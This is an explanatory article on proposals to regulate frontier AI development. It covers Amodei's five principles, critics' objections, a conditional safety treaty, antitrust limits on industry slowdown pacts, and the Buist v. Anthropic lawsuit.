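Amodei wants to go further and let a public agency set the thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles he proposed on 30 November 2026, which would apply only to frontier developers:

1. Developers assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they report serious incidents.
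2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer has to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
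5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and can block models that pass them without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei proposes no values for these thresholds. In September he had also considered limiting the compute that developers use for capabilities research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. A developer that doubles its safety effort can earn the right to continue under a threshold, but a compute cap would slow it just as much as if it had done nothing extra.

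The waiting period handles uncertainty well, because nobody has to show that a model is dangerous before the wait begins. But somebody has to decide what "much more capable" means. If the rule applied to any model that scores ten points higher than the one before, a developer could train a series of models that each score nine points higher and never have to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

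The other blocking powers depend more on judgement. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model without showing that harm was imminent. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Mowshowitz quotes two more limits, that a federal act should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. Liability would partly offset the incentive for vague wording, because a court could find a company careless even if it had fully followed its own framework.

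### Objections from both directions

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is right about the waiting period alone, because a 90-day wait still permits about four generations of models a year, and each could be a large step. The fifth principle could stop this succession of models, but only if the agency sets its thresholds low enough.

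Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead propose the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Politicians could argue about whether a new law was comprehensive enough to end the pause, but its text would be public. The trigger for the permanent ban is much less certain, because models already surpass people at some intellectual tasks and not at others.

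Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might later do. They warn that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, testing by an agency may be worse than no testing, since people would relax after a model passed a meaningless test. This objection applies more to Amodei's second principle than to his fourth, which slows developers down whether or not the tests work.

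Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the proposals but distrusts Anthropic's commitment to them. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the only bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. A regulator that must show imminent harm can seldom act while a threshold is uncertain, so the draft would have withheld the power that the November principles would grant. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic's commitment by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

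Others fear that the rules would mostly protect the companies that help to write them. Freedom Bunker reports that the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam sees the regulator as the plan's weak point, because Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write rules that keep newcomers out. A start-up below the frontier would have no new duties, so this objection applies mainly to companies about to reach it.

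Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) charges that the outside evaluators would come from a movement that Anthropic and its associates fund. Whether or not that is true, evaluators who share a developer's views or depend on its money are a weak check on it. A law could reduce the problem by having the agency choose and pay the evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked in September whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. His objection applies more strongly to a pact between companies than to an agency that can overrule them.

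David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objects to any agency that approves models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling such a body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicts that models would wait in line while China moved ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US framework for giving the government too little power over releases. A government centre would test every frontier model, but it couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline.

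Both criticisms depend on what happens when the agency hasn't finished testing a model by the deadline. Suppose five developers each produce four models a year and the agency can test 12. If developers may release a model once the deadline passes, eight untested models reach the public each year. If they have to wait for a result, the queue grows by eight a year. More staff would help with both problems, but lawmakers still have to decide whether a late result should hold up the developer or let an untested model reach the public.

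Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The more Chinese progress relies on American models, the more this would reduce the advantage China gained from an American slowdown.

No version is close to passing. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature, and he has rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

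### A treaty with two triggers

A national law can't bind developers abroad. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty with two triggers, a compute threshold and unacceptable risk. Any training run above the threshold would come under strict oversight, and an international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. If the risks proved unacceptable, the institutes could pause development.

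Under the treaty, passing a compute threshold leads only to an audit, and countries can agree fairly easily on whether a developer has passed it. People outside the company later answer the harder question of whether the risk is acceptable. Amodei's plan divides these decisions in a similar way within one country, except that he doesn't define a frontier developer by a number. Either plan could still miss developer B, the treaty if its threshold were too high and Amodei's if the law's definition of a frontier developer were too narrow.

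Other treaty proposals rely on compute alone for longer. One by Tolga Bilge would move models above 10²³ operations into a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10²⁵. In the earlier example, A's weaker model would be illegal, while B's more dangerous one would be just within the laboratory's limit. The proposal leaves less to argue about than the conditional treaty, but it can't exempt a developer whose model turns out to be safe.

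The institutes' power to pause would depend on tests that can't yet show a model is safe, as the UK's institute has acknowledged. Whether a developer has to pause may therefore depend on who has to prove what. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger and suggests designing tests to provide it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence of safety. If the experts can't agree whether B's model scores 45 or 60 percent, B can continue under Righetti's approach but has to stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

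Governments would have their own reasons to disagree. A country whose developers lead may suspect that others want a pause to catch up, while a country that is behind may suspect that the leader's institute will be lenient with its own companies. Joint audits would help only if the institutes shared enough evidence to settle these suspicions, and that evidence could include commercial and military secrets.

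### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Until a law or treaty exists, American developers could agree among themselves to slow down, but the agreement might violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including those whose only purpose is to limit output. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

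A joint promise to slow AI development could count as a limit on output under antitrust law, because customers would wait longer for better models. It might be illegal even if the developers meant well. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cites, a society of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. Developers that share safety research but set their own timetables face much less legal risk. So does a developer that accepts embedded evaluators, since it can do that without involving its rivals.

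A company may also decide on its own to slow down, even after watching a rival do so, because parallel behaviour without an agreement isn't illegal. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore carries little antitrust risk. A participation condition, such as "We will pause if you do", is riskier. It can give a rival a reason to stop, but it is also an offer, and a rival that publicly accepts it may have made an agreement.

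### The lawsuit of September 2026

Four consumers made this argument in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of a proposed national class of subscribers. They claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes a subscription worth less.

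The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's September essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a government waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision not to wait as proof of intent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the employees' July letter.

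According to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals making the decision privately, but not to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They also don't claim that the danger is invented.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and "I agree that we should slow down" may be only a shared opinion. None of the public replies set a speed, a date or a capability threshold. This vagueness makes the pledges hard to enforce, but it may help the companies in court. The plaintiffs will also need to show that customers lost something, which may be difficult because Google, for one, launched several models that autumn.

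The court has so far ruled only on procedure, not on whether the companies made an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from those against the other defendants and send them to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and by 16 November the judge had denied the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

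The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. If a slowdown took 5 percent off the value of a $20 monthly subscription for three months, each subscriber would lose $3. With 50 million subscribers, triple damages would come to $450 million. In California, a developer that broke its own safety framework would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. On these numbers, companies could owe far more for slowing down together than for breaking their own frameworks.

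### What an exemption would change

The waiver Amodei wanted would cover only "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. It would let developers compare test results and agree on what a threshold means. It wouldn't necessarily let them promise to stop when they reach the threshold, because that promise, unlike the conversations, resembles a limit on output.

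The form of the permission matters as much as its scope. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. An act of Congress could prevent those suits. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge certain joint research under the more lenient rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. Holland & Knight thinks the act would only partly protect pacing agreements.

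Congress could make a new exemption conditional as well. The exemption might protect an agreement only if an agency had approved the threshold, the terms were public, and the pause ended on a fixed date unless the agency renewed it. These conditions would make it harder for developers to use safety as an excuse to save money or shut out a competitor. But the exemption would protect only developers who chose to join the agreement, and it would not protect them from other countries' competition laws.

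If Congress instead required every frontier developer to wait, as Amodei's fourth principle would, the companies wouldn't need an agreement. A developer that wanted to keep racing could no longer opt out by refusing to sign one.
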